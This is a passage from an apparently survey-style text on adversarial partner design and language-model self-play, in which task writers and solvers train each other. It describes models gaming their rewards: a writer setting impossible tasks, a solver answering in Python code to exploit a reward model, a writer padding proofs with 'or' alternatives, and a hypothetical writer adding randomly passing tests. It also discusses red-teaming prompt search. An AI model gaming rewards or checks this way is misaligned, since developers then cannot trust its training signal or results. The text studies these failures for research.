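In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) avoid the incentive to sabotage by not training an adversary. Their program makes each practice partner by mixing the learning agent's policy with random actions, in proportions that vary from partner to partner. Some partners also favour certain actions throughout, as people often do. The program plays several games with each candidate and keeps the candidates whose scores vary most.

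If every game earns either 0 or $R$, and the pair succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is $R^2p(1-p)$. This is the learnability score from maze design multiplied by the constant $R^2$, so a partner that ruins every game scores zero. But as with the T-maze, luck alone can produce a high score, for example when a partner randomly decides whether to cooperate in each game.

Across five Overcooked kitchens, agents trained this way averaged 94.4 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 76.8 for an earlier method that used a fixed proportion of random actions. Choosing among the new partners at random instead of by variance still gave 90.0, so most of the improvement came from the greater variety of partners.

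Mixing random actions into a copy of the learning agent makes the copy clumsy or biased, but is unlikely to make it a skilled partner with a different convention. For example, if the agent always walks clockwise, random actions won't turn its copy into a cook who reliably walks anticlockwise. ROTATE can train such a partner from scratch, and GOAT can find one if the recordings contain one.

In the 2026 conference version of the partner-design paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues add Level-Based Foraging to the tests. They describe the method's performance as consistently strong, whereas in the 2025 abstract they wrote that it consistently outperformed the alternatives. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues that agents trained with populations of partners often adapt little beyond what they met in training. The method in *Partner Capability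 Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) doesn't need a population prepared in advance, because the agent learns a model of what its current partner can do.

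## Language models that set impossible tasks for each other

Language models now write practice questions and programming problems for each other to solve, or a single model both writes and solves them. Developers hope to rely less on tasks written by people, which are expensive and limited in number. Researchers usually call this self-play, although the two roles do different jobs. The task writer is the adversary, much like the maze designer, and the solver is the victim.

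*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a plain minimax version of self-play, in which a single model both writes tasks and solves them. The solver writes several answers to each task $q$, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them. The solver is trained to raise the average score, $V(q)$, and the task writer receives $-V(q)$ as its reward.

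An impossible task keeps $V(q)$ low however much the solver learns. In examples from training, the writer began with an ordinary question about Montessori schools. After 1,000 rounds, it asked the solver to "follow these steps" to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a 12-litre scuba tank, but gave no steps. The solver replied that this was probably impossible, then designed a submarine anyway. It calculated the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. After 1,500 rounds, the writer asked for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

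The two roles have exactly opposed rewards, so this version is a zero-sum game. This rules out self-sabotage, because the writer gives up nothing by setting an impossible task. The writer can still set such tasks, though, because unlike a Go player, it decides what the solver has to do.

### Paying for tasks that the solver sometimes solves

The usual remedy resembles learnability in maze design: the writer earns a reward only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that succeed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, pay the writer

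$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted this reward for a model that plants bugs in software and then repairs them:

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails a validity check}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

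Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that peaks in the middle,

$$r = 1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that match its own most common answer. They use this agreement in place of a true success rate.

The table gives each reward at four success rates, before any penalty for repetition. The entries for Kuba and colleagues apply if a successful answer scores 1 and a failed one 0. $Q$ is a quality score that they added later.

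| Reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuba and colleagues, without quality score | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Kuba and colleagues, with quality score | $Q$ | $Q-0.1$ | $Q-0.5$ | $Q-1$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues, valid bugs | −0.8 | 0.82 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, using agreement | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the minimax reward is highest when the solver always fails. The Absolute Zero reward is highest for tasks with the lowest success rate above zero, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. The bug-planting reward ranks valid tasks in the same order, because it equals 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward, minus 0.8.

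In practice, the writer can't aim for a success rate just above zero, because the solver makes only a few attempts at each task. Wei and colleagues allow eight. If the solver has a probability $p$ of fixing a bug on each attempt, the writer's expected reward for a valid bug is

$$1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8.$$

If the solver has a 10% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt ($p=0.1$), all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the bug then earns the same penalty as an impossible one. This lowers the expected reward to 0.05, compared with 0.09 for a bug that the solver fixes half the time. The expected reward peaks at about $p=0.26$ (the paper gives around 0.2). With so few attempts, the writer does best with moderately hard tasks and has little reason to set very hard ones that the solver could eventually learn to do.

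### Checking tasks before the solver attempts them

A success rate is informative only if the grading is correct. In Absolute Zero, the writer proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the reference output, so the writer can't supply a wrong one. The solver is given part of this material and has to work out the rest, such as the output or an input that would produce it. The writer loses a full point for a proposal that fails the checks.

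Wei and colleagues need more elaborate checks because their writer works on real software projects. The writer chooses a set of tests, changes the code so that some of them fail, and then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the buggy code and a description of the missing tests. Before the solver starts, a program confirms that the tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail on the buggy code, and that weakening the tests hides some of the failures. The program also undoes the change to each file separately to confirm that every change contributes to the bug.

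The original code passes the tests, so every accepted bug has at least one known solution. Asymmetric self-play gets a similar guarantee by having Alice reach each goal before Bob attempts it. A task with a known solution may still be far too hard for the solver, so the reward also depends on $s$.

That second part of the reward made little difference. When Wei and colleagues gave the writer a reward of 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't, the trained model repaired software almost as well. They suspect that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the writer to learn from it what makes a bug hard. They also think that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste computation without harming the solver. Both versions kept the validity checks, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without them.

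The instructions to the writer mattered more. When asked only to introduce bugs, the writer made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. Telling the writer to delete substantial pieces of code worked better. The best instructions also told it to restore old code from the project's history, which brought back more realistic bugs. With these instructions, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose by 10.4 percentage points. It also did better than a model trained on problem descriptions and tests from human sources.

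A valid task isn't necessarily useful for training the solver, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) treats validity and usefulness as separate requirements. A program can check with little computation that a maths problem is clearly stated or that a bug breaks a test, but measuring usefulness normally requires many attempts by the solver. The paper's method trains the task writer without most of those attempts. *Tool-R0* (2026), on models that learn to use software tools, reports rare cases of tasks that passed the automatic checks but gave the solver poor training, and fewer such cases with stronger models.

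### When the solver's vote becomes the answer key

R-Zero's writer sets mathematics questions in ordinary language, so there is no interpreter to supply correct answers. Instead, the solver answers each question ten times, then trains to give its most common answer.

This weakens the protection against bad questions. A question that the solver always gets wrong can earn the writer the full reward if half the answers contain the same mistake. A question with two natural readings can also earn it if the solver chooses each reading half the time. Huang and colleagues filter the questions before training the solver, keeping those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. They argue that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly posed question. The filter would remove a question that produced ten different answers but keep the one with two readings.

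They sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds of training and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge how often the vote was wrong. The reference answers were correct for 79% of questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The questions also became harder. The solver saved after the first round got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third. GPT-4o makes mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but by the third round a large share of the training was probably rewarding wrong answers.

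The writer could also earn a high reward by asking the same good question repeatedly. Huang and colleagues group similarly worded questions in each batch and subtract the group's share of the batch from the reward. A writer that filled the whole batch with versions of one question would therefore earn nothing. They tested this penalty and the filter separately on a model with four billion parameters:

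| Version | Average on mathematics tests | Average on general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Solver trained with an untrained question writer | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Full method | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.8 | 28.7 |
| Without the filter | 47.4 | 26.7 |

Without the repetition penalty, training the question writer was hardly better than leaving it untrained. Without the filter, the solver still improved at mathematics, but its general reasoning ended up close to its starting level. Neither test removed the reward for middling agreement, so the table doesn't show how much that reward contributes.

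Even with the full method, the model's mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 46.5 after the fourth. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did best after the first round and then declined. The worsening answer key is a plausible cause, but the experiments don't rule out others. *Tool-R0* describes a similar pattern in which smaller models often stop improving within a few rounds and larger ones improve for longer.

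One alternative is to let the writer see a document that the solver can't. In *WIST* (2026), the writer reads a web page, produces both a question and its answer, and is penalized if the pair is invalid. The reward for a valid question peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, which also uses the source text to supervise the solver. The answer key no longer depends on the solver's vote, but the writer could still misread the document.

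Even when the reference answers are reliable, questions of medium difficulty may not be the best ones to train on. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, argues that the solver's uncertainty is often a poor predictor of whether a question will teach it to use tools.

### Adding a score for quality

Open-ended requests have no interpreter and often no single correct answer, so Kuba and colleagues tried to measure quality directly. The original model, kept fixed, gives each exchange up to seven points. Two points are for a clear task and five for a clear, helpful response. If $V_Q$ is the average quality score across the solver's answers, the writer receives

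$$-V(q)+V_Q(q).$$

None of the seven criteria covers whether the task is possible. A clearly worded request for an impossible submarine could earn both points for the task, but it would probably lose points for the response, so the score discourages impossible tasks indirectly. However, the score also rewards the writer when the solver answers well, which works against the first term. Which of the two has more influence depends on their scales. If success counted for only 0 or 1, as in the earlier table, an unscaled seven-point score could easily outweigh it.

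The quality score helped slightly in the first experiment and more in the second. Kuba and colleagues measured how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, with another language model as the judge. Self-play won 40.1% of comparisons without the quality score and 40.6% with it, while ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. (Ties count separately, so the original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself.) When they then applied self-play to the model already trained on the existing instructions, its win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the quality score and fell to 40.0% without it.

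Some of their other runs had degenerated into nonsense. With an older reward model, the solver often learned to answer ordinary questions in Python code, which evidently scored well. The solver was exploiting the reward, so a better task writer wouldn't have fixed the problem. They report that with the quality score, training could continue more or less indefinitely, but the published examples stop at 1,500 rounds.

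A model can also learn to exploit a quality score. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested judge models on 150 examples designed to expose a bias towards length, formatting or tone. Generative reward models, which write out their judgements, still had room for improvement, unlike the models that self-play studies commonly use as judges. Giving the judges a detailed list of criteria made every model more reliable. A seven-point list like the one above is therefore probably better than asking for an overall impression, but a writer trained against it for long enough may still find its gaps.

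### Prompts that make another model misbehave

Researchers also train models to find prompts that make another model misbehave, usually so that developers can correct the problem. If the reward depends only on the victim's reply, the prompt doesn't have to mean anything. The victim has had little practice with meaningless text, so its replies are hard to predict, and a long search may find some that score well, or that the scoring program merely misjudges. A fluency penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi(q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(q))$ from the reward for prompt $q$, where $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary language model and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Suppose one prompt is $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times less likely than another under the ordinary model. With ideal training, the unlikely prompt would have to earn $20\beta$ more reward to appear equally often.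 Kuba and colleagues apply this penalty to their task writer and credit it with preventing meaningless text. The remaining prompts look more like something a person would type, so the failures they cause are easier to interpret. But, as with likelihood penalties in simulated traffic, the search may then miss real weaknesses, because someone who wants a model to misbehave can type meaningless text if it works. Fluent text can also mislead the scoring program, so developers still need to read the replies.

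### Solvable tasks that teach nothing

A task can pass the validity checks and have an ideal success rate without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues point out that a writer with control over the tests could add one that passes at random, and choose the probability that earns it the highest expected reward whatever the solver does. This resembles the T-maze problem, except that the writer can set the odds. Requiring tests to give the same result every time wouldn't fully solve it, because the writer could make the result depend on an arbitrary feature of the solver's code. The argument is theoretical, and a model may never discover such a strategy in training.

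A writer with less freedom could still adjust only one kind of difficulty. For example, it might set long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improved. The solver would keep failing at the desired rate but practise only multiplication. Every problem would be valid, with a correct answer and new numbers.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that long training can produce something similar. Their solver tried to prove 3,323 target problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each target that the solver hadn't yet proved, the writer produced a simpler, related problem. The writer's reward was zero if this problem was among the easiest 30% in the batch or if the solver never proved it, and $1-s$ otherwise.

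They multiplied this reward by a score from a third role, the Guide. The Guide is a fixed copy of the starting model that judges whether a problem is relevant to its target and cleanly stated. Without the Guide, the writer eventually produced long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or". Nearly 100% of its problems came to have this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions became almost ten times as long. Proving any one alternative proves the whole statement, so the extra alternatives probably made the problem harder mainly by obscuring which one was easy to prove.

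The solver received many more solvable problems from this writer, yet it proved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the targets each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The gap is small, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The change in the problems is much clearer evidence of collapse. It appeared only after about four million proof attempts, so studies with shorter training could easily have missed it.

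A degenerating writer was still better than one that didn't learn. When Bailey and colleagues froze the writer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced and ended up doing worse than with a writer that kept learning without the Guide. Showing the writer the target problems also helped. A writer that saw no targets and had no Guide produced plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than if it had trained on the targets alone.

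The solver can also cause a collapse. With one common training algorithm, the solver's answers quickly became almost identical across attempts, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The writer received no reward in either case and stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on its correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

The Guide's success depended partly on human judgement, because during a long trial run the researchers read the generated problems, identified flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give problems with those flaws lower scores. The Guide may therefore be better at catching this kind of collapse than a new one. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a Guide that also learns. *D²Evo* (2026) tries to prevent drift by giving the problem writer real problems as examples, chosen each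 round to be moderately difficult for the current solver.

Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the writer close to its original instructions and to real software, and stopping self-play before the writer finds its best strategy. They trained for 150 steps. Bailey and colleagues made useful progress over 200 rounds, with many more attempts than earlier studies had used, but they used the unsolved targets and the Guide to keep the writer's problems relevant.

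## What penalties and constraints select in the same small games

Researchers tested penalties, regret and rationality constraints in different games, so their scores can't be compared directly. We can compare them more fairly in a game with a payoff table small enough to solve by hand. Lauffer and colleagues used the following game, in which two players want to meet but prefer different meeting points. The first number in each cell is the victim's reward and the second is the adversary's.

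| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary that only minimises the victim's reward always plays E, which makes both players lose 1 whatever the victim does. There are two better attacks. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can play D to cut the victim's reward from 3 to 0, and the victim could get 2 by switching to B. If the victim always plays B, the adversary can play C to hold the victim's reward to 1, and the victim could get 3 by switching to A. A self-interested partner might also play C or D, since C is its best response to A and D is its best response to B.

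If we assume that training works perfectly, we can work out with simple arithmetic which remedies lead the adversary to these two attacks. Lauffer and colleagues also trained agents on this game, so their results partly check the arithmetic.

### Charging the adversary for its own losses

The most direct remedy is to make the adversary care about its own reward. With penalty weight $w$, it maximises

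$$-U_v + wU_a.$$

Wachi's driving adversary had an objective of this kind, with its weight on harm playing the part of $1/w$. The adversary's scores in the meeting game are:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | $2w-3$ | $0$ | $1-w$ |
| **Victim plays B** | $w-1$ | $3w-2$ | $1-w$ |

If the victim plays A, the adversary chooses E when $w$ is below 1, D when $w$ is between 1 and 1.5, and C when $w$ is above 1.5. If the victim plays B, the adversary chooses E when $w$ is below 0.75 and D when $w$ is above 0.75. The adversary never chooses C against B, so it doesn't find the second attack at any weight.

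The reason is that C is an inefficient way to hurt a victim that plays B. The adversary gets its highest payoff against B by playing D. Switching from D to C lowers the adversary's payoff by 2 and the victim's by 1, while switching from D to E lowers the adversary's by 4 and the victim's by 3. E does more harm for each point the adversary gives up. A weight low enough to make the adversary prefer C to D also makes it prefer E to C.

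With weights between 1 and 1.5, the adversary finds the attack on A, but it also plays D against every mixture of A and B. A learning victim responds by always playing B. This gives the adversary its favourite outcome, and the victim never practises with a partner that prefers C.

The right weight also depends on the units of reward. Doubling all of the adversary's rewards would halve every threshold without changing the players' incentives in the game.

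In a common-payoff game with shared reward $U$, the objective becomes

$$(w-1)U.$$

The adversary sabotages the game by minimising the shared reward if $w$ is below 1, and cooperates fully by maximising it if $w$ is above 1. Adjusting the weight can't produce anything in between. At exactly 1, every action scores zero, so none is better than another.

### Maximising the gap between the players

With a weight of 1, the adversary maximises its own expected reward minus the victim's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this objective against frozen victims in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. They designed it for competitive games that aren't exactly zero-sum, where an adversary that maximises only its own reward may do the victim little harm. In a zero-sum game, the difference is twice the adversary's own reward, so the two objectives select the same policies.

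In the meeting game, the adversary's lead over a victim that plays A is −1 when the adversary plays C and 0 when it plays D or E. The objective gives the useful attack and sabotage the same score, because a loss shared equally by both players cancels out.

The same cancellation may explain a result in Sumo with four-legged robots. In Guo and colleagues' version, a match is a draw if a player leaves the arena without touching its opponent. Their adversary learned to jump out, while one trained only on its own reward stood still. The jumping adversary won or drew about 88% of matches. Hiding the adversary from the victim made almost no difference, as would be expected if the adversary was exploiting the draw rule rather than confusing the victim.

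Under the payoffs of Bansal and colleagues, the difference between the players' rewards is 2000 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2000 for a loss. If staying in the ring leads to a win with probability $p$ and otherwise to a loss, the average difference is $2000(2p-1)$. Jumping out leads to a draw, so it gives a better average difference whenever $p$ is below one half. An adversary trained only on its own reward would stay in the ring for any chance of winning, since a draw gives it no more reward than a loss.

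The objective was much more successful in the video game StarCraft II, where Guo and colleagues report that the adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for an adversary trained on its own reward. After retraining against the stronger adversary, the victim avoided defeat in 89% of games against it and won 83% of games against an ordinary opponent, up from 46%, so here the victim learned something useful from the attack. A fixed weight of 1 can work well when the adversary has no easy way to hurt both sides equally.

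### Charging the adversary for unlikely behaviour

A likelihood penalty ignores the adversary's reward and asks how often ordinary players make the same choice. Suppose they choose C 60% of the time, D 35% and E 5%. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of action $a$ and $\beta$ is the penalty weight, the adversary maximises

$$-U_v+\beta\log p(a).$$

Against A, the adversary chooses E when $\beta$ is below about 0.51, D when $\beta$ is between about 0.51 and 5.57, and C above that. Against B, it chooses E when $\beta$ is below about 0.80 and C above that. The adversary therefore finds both attacks, D against A and C against B, at any $\beta$ between about 0.80 and 5.57. No penalty on the adversary's own losses could achieve this.

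This success depends on the assumed frequencies. If ordinary players chose C 94% of the time, D 1% and E 5%, the adversary would never choose D, because D would be both rarer and less harmful than E. Yet D is a sensible choice for a partner. If players chose E as often as C, and D less often, the adversary would choose E at every weight. A model trained on recordings that contain a lot of sabotage could cause this second failure.

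A weight that works against a fixed victim may also fail when the victim mixes its choices. At $\beta=1$, with the original frequencies, the adversary finds both attacks on a victim that always plays the same row. But if the victim plays A between about 24% and 53% of the time, neither C nor D hurts it enough, and the adversary returns to E. The weight has to exceed about 1.13 for the adversary to avoid E against every mixture.

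The fluency penalty used with language models behaves a little differently, because it also rewards the adversary for varying its choices. With ideal training, the adversary plays each action with probability proportional to

$$p(a)\,e^{-U_v/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$, it plays D 68% of the time against A but still plays E 26% of the time. Against B, it plays C 55% of the time and E 34% of the time. The penalty makes sabotage less common but doesn't eliminate it.

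### Regret and the rationality constraint

An adversary that maximizes exact regret finds both attacks without a weight. The victim can earn at most 3 against C, 2 against D and −1 against E. If the victim plays A, its regret is 0 against C, 2 against D and 0 against E, so the adversary chooses D. If the victim plays B, those regrets are 2, 0 and 0, so the adversary chooses C.

Yet Lauffer and colleagues report that PAIRED, which trains on regret, ended up playing E in this game. A likely explanation is that PAIRED has to estimate regret using a second learner, the antagonist. If the antagonist plays A with probability $r$ and the victim plays A with probability $p$, the estimates are $2(r-p)$ for C, $2(p-r)$ for D and zero for E. Once $r = p$, all three estimates are zero, so the adversary has no reason to avoid E. While it plays E, neither learner has any reason to change.

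The adversary also finds both attacks under the rationality constraint. Against an imaginary partner that plays A with probability $p'$, it earns $1+p'$ from C, $3-3p'$ from D and −1 from E. C is a best response when $p'$ is at least one half, and D when it is at most one half. E is never a best response, so the constraint rules it out. Of the two remaining actions, D hurts A more and C hurts B more.

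This table shows what each objective selects at a few representative weights:

| Objective | Choice against A | Choice against B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the victim's reward | E | E |
| Own-loss penalty, $w=0.9$ | E | D |
| Own-loss penalty, $w=1.25$ | D | D |
| Own-loss penalty, $w=2$ | C | D |
| Likelihood penalty, $\beta=0.6$ | D | E |
| Likelihood penalty, $\beta=2$ | D | C |
| Likelihood penalty, $\beta=6$ | C | C |
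| Exact regret | D | C |
| Rationality constraint | D | C |

Objectives that find the same attacks can still train different victims. When the victim learns too, it settles on the mixture that does best by the adversary's measure:

| Adversary's objective | How often the victim plays A | Victim's reward against C | Victim's reward against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-loss penalty, $w=1.25$ | 0% | 1 | 2 |
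| Likelihood penalty, $\beta=2$ | 52% | 2.04 | 0.96 |
| Exact regret | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Rationality constraint | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The constraint gives the victim the highest guaranteed reward against a rational partner. Regret equalises how far the victim falls short of the best possible reward, which is 1 against either partner. A developer who cares about the lowest score would therefore prefer the constraint, while one who cares about missed opportunities would prefer regret. The adversary that produces the constrained result plays C and D equally often, which matches what Lauffer and colleagues observed when training with Rational Policy Gradient.

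### When regret accepts an irrational partner

Regret and the constraint disagree in the earlier common-payoff game with two actions worth 0.9 and one that always pays 1. Here E is the good action:

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only a mismatch causes regret, so a regret-maximising adversary plays D against a victim that plays A. The rationality constraint allows only E, because neither C nor D can ever earn as much as E. Under an own-loss penalty, the adversary plays D when the penalty's weight is below 1 and E when it is above 1.

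Whether D is a useful attack depends on which partners the victim will meet. A real partner might not know about E, and practising with C and D would then teach the victim to play each row half the time, for an expected 0.45 against either. This practice doesn't lower the victim's score against E in this game, because both rows earn 1 against it. If every partner knows about E, though, D is a false alarm. The constraint avoids this false alarm, but an adversary that always plays E gives the victim no reason to prefer any row, so it may remain unprepared for a partner that makes mistakes.

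### Best responses and dominated actions

One action strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the other player does. In the last game, E strictly dominates both C and D. A random mixture of actions can also dominate an action. Suppose the adversary in the meeting game had an extra action that always gave it a payoff of 1.2. Neither C nor D alone would dominate this action, because C earns less than 1.2 against B and D earns less against A. Playing C three-quarters of the time and D otherwise earns 1.5 on average against either A or B, so the mixture dominates the extra action, which is therefore never a best response.

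According to the research note *Equivalence between best responses and undominated*, David Pearce showed that, in any finite game, a strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponents exactly when no mixture strictly dominates it. For a two-player table, the rationality constraint therefore has the same effect as deleting the adversary's strictly dominated strategies once.

Hillas and Kohlberg explain that the two tests agree when the set of possible beliefs about the partner is convex, which means that any weighted average of two allowed beliefs is also allowed. In a table, a partner that randomises between rows can reproduce any such average, but in a longer game a partner without memory can't always do so, and the tests may disagree there.

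For example, suppose a partner goes left or right in each of two rounds, and the adversary has to match it in the second. The adversary can watch the first round but loses a little reward for doing so. Watching is worthwhile if the partner always goes the same way and the adversary doesn't know which. But if a memoryless partner goes left with a known probability in each round, its first move doesn't help the adversary predict its second. Watching is therefore never a best response to a single memoryless policy, although it is a sensible response to uncertainty about the partner. Lauffer and colleagues define the constraint for memoryless policies and say that their methods also work for policies with memory. If memory is allowed, watching can be a best response in this example, because a partner can choose a direction at random and repeat it.

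### A partner that makes sabotage rational

The constraint no longer rules out E if the victim in the meeting game has a third row, Z, that pays both players −1 whatever the adversary does. Against a partner that plays Z, the adversary earns −1 from C, D or E, so all three are best responses and E satisfies the constraint. An adversary that minimises the victim's reward will then play E again.

Larger games often contain a policy like Z. In STORM, a partner that never collects a coin leaves both players with zero, so every policy, including collecting no coins, is a best response to it. Taken literally, the constraint excludes no policy in that game. An Overcooked partner that kept the plates out of reach from the start would have much the same effect.

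Rational Policy Gradient is less exposed to this loophole than the definition. If the manipulator plays Z, every action earns the adversary the same reward, so its expected learning step is zero. The manipulator can therefore stop the adversary from unlearning E but can't teach E to an adversary that doesn't already play it. Any chance that the manipulator plays A or B pushes the adversary away from E, though a very small chance may push too weakly to matter. The collapsed manipulators that Lauffer and colleagues saw with poor settings may have caused this problem in practice, since they earned very little reward.

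Requiring the adversary to be a best response to a partner that plays every action with some positive probability closes the loophole in the table. If the partner plays A, B and Z with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $z$, C earns $2a+b-z$ and E earns −1. Because the probabilities add up to 1, C's advantage is

$$(2a+b-z)-(-1)=3a+2b,$$

which is positive whenever the partner has any chance of playing A or B. C and D both pass the new test, since C is best when $a$ exceeds $b$ and D is best when $b$ exceeds $a$.

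This stricter test excludes weakly dominated actions, those for which some alternative never earns less and sometimes earns more. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, calls a strategy that passes a cautious best response, and credits Pearce with proving that a strategy passes exactly when it is not weakly dominated. The Sumo adversary that jumps out of the ring would fail the test under the 2017 payoffs, because jumping out is a best response only to an opponent the adversary can never beat, and an opponent that tries every action will sometimes fall over.

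The same requirement helps with sabotage that happens late in a game. In one of Hammond's examples, the first player can stop at once or let the second player choose between receiving 2 and receiving 3. Choosing 2 is a best response only if the first player always stops, because then the second player never gets to choose. Similarly, an agent that gives up when its partner fails to answer a signal loses reward if the partner sometimes fails to answer and the pair could still have scored. But the incentive to keep playing may be tiny. If a partner misses the signal once in 1,000 games and giving up loses 10 points, the average loss is only 0.01 points per game, which noise in training could easily hide.

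### Asking whether the imaginary partner is rational too

The rationality constraint requires the adversary to respond sensibly to some other player, but that player need not behave sensibly. Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), both published in *Econometrica*, developed a stricter requirement called rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do, where every strategy the belief treats as possible is itself a best response to some such belief, and so on without end. In two-player games, the rationalizable strategies are the ones that remain after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies until there are no more to delete.

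These extra rounds do not remove row Z. If the adversary plays E, every row gives the victim −1, so Z is a best response to E, and E is a best response to Z. Each therefore justifies keeping the other, however many rounds the test runs. Hammond proves more generally that any strategy used in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, is rationalizable.

Bernheim illustrates the weakness with a game in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is the only sensible choice, yet every number is rationalizable. A player can justify naming 50 by expecting the opponent to name 51, the opponent can justify 51 by expecting 52, and so on. Bernheim doesn't consider such choices strictly irrational, because they make sense to a player who is certain what the opponent will do, but such certainty seems implausible. His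 remedy, which builds on earlier work by Reinhard Selten and Roger Myerson, gives every strategy at least a tiny probability of being played by mistake.

Caution by itself isn't enough either. Suppose a row F replaces Z and gives both players −3 if the adversary plays C or D and −2 if it plays E. No sensible victim would play F, because A strictly dominates it. But E is the best response to F, and it remains the best response to a partner that plays F 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. That partner plays every action, so E passes the cautious test. A second round of deletion solves the problem, because the first round removes F and E is then not a best response to any remaining partner.

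Pearce's cautious rationalizability combines the two requirements and excludes E in both examples. It would be harder to apply to a learned adversary, because the manipulator in Rational Policy Gradient is free to play F. The manipulator would need its own rationality constraint, and perhaps another manipulator to enforce it. The stricter test would also exclude partners that respond sensibly to someone else's incompetence, and a victim that has to work with beginners may well meet such partners.

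## How to tell whether an adversary's success means anything

Before interpreting an attack, a developer has to decide which real partners or opponents the adversary stands for. An adversary that blocks the plate dispenser is a poor test of a cook whose partners will all want to serve soup, but a fair test if a partner might break down or be hacked. The rationality constraint is meant to rule out blocking in both cases, so it can hide a real danger in the second.

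### When the saboteur is real

Engineers call a fault Byzantine when a component seems to work but may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained teams to cope with one such member. An attacker picks one agent at the start of each episode and controls all its actions until the end. The other agents don't know which one it is, and their policies stay fixed during a test.

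Some earlier methods treated every teammate as hostile, which can make agents too cautious. Li and colleagues gave each agent a network that uses the agent's observations so far to estimate which teammate is hostile. The agent can then guard against that teammate and work with the others.

The test was a StarCraft battle of four marines, one of them hostile to its own team, against three enemy marines. Marines in this benchmark can't shoot their own side, so the hostile one harms its team by refusing to fight and misleading the others. In one battle it walked away and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face three enemies. Teams trained with the new method scored close to 20, the most they could earn under attack, and did as well as teams that knew which marine was hostile.

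Sabotage ruins training when the victim can do nothing about it. These teams still learned something useful from a marine that refused to fight, even though it acted against its own interest, because the other three marines had an even fight against three enemies.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack the coordination between teammates instead of the score. In each training episode, their program randomly splits the team into two groups, the smaller with at most half the agents. It blanks out the parts of each agent's observations that reveal most about the other group. At random moments, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to what the other group is doing. In the battles the researchers examined closely, these replacement actions were usually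 retreats. The replacements can become more frequent once the team wins at least 80% of its battles.

The table shows how often teams of eight marines beat eight enemies. The middle column gives the best result among seven other methods for training robust teams, and the best method differs from row to row.

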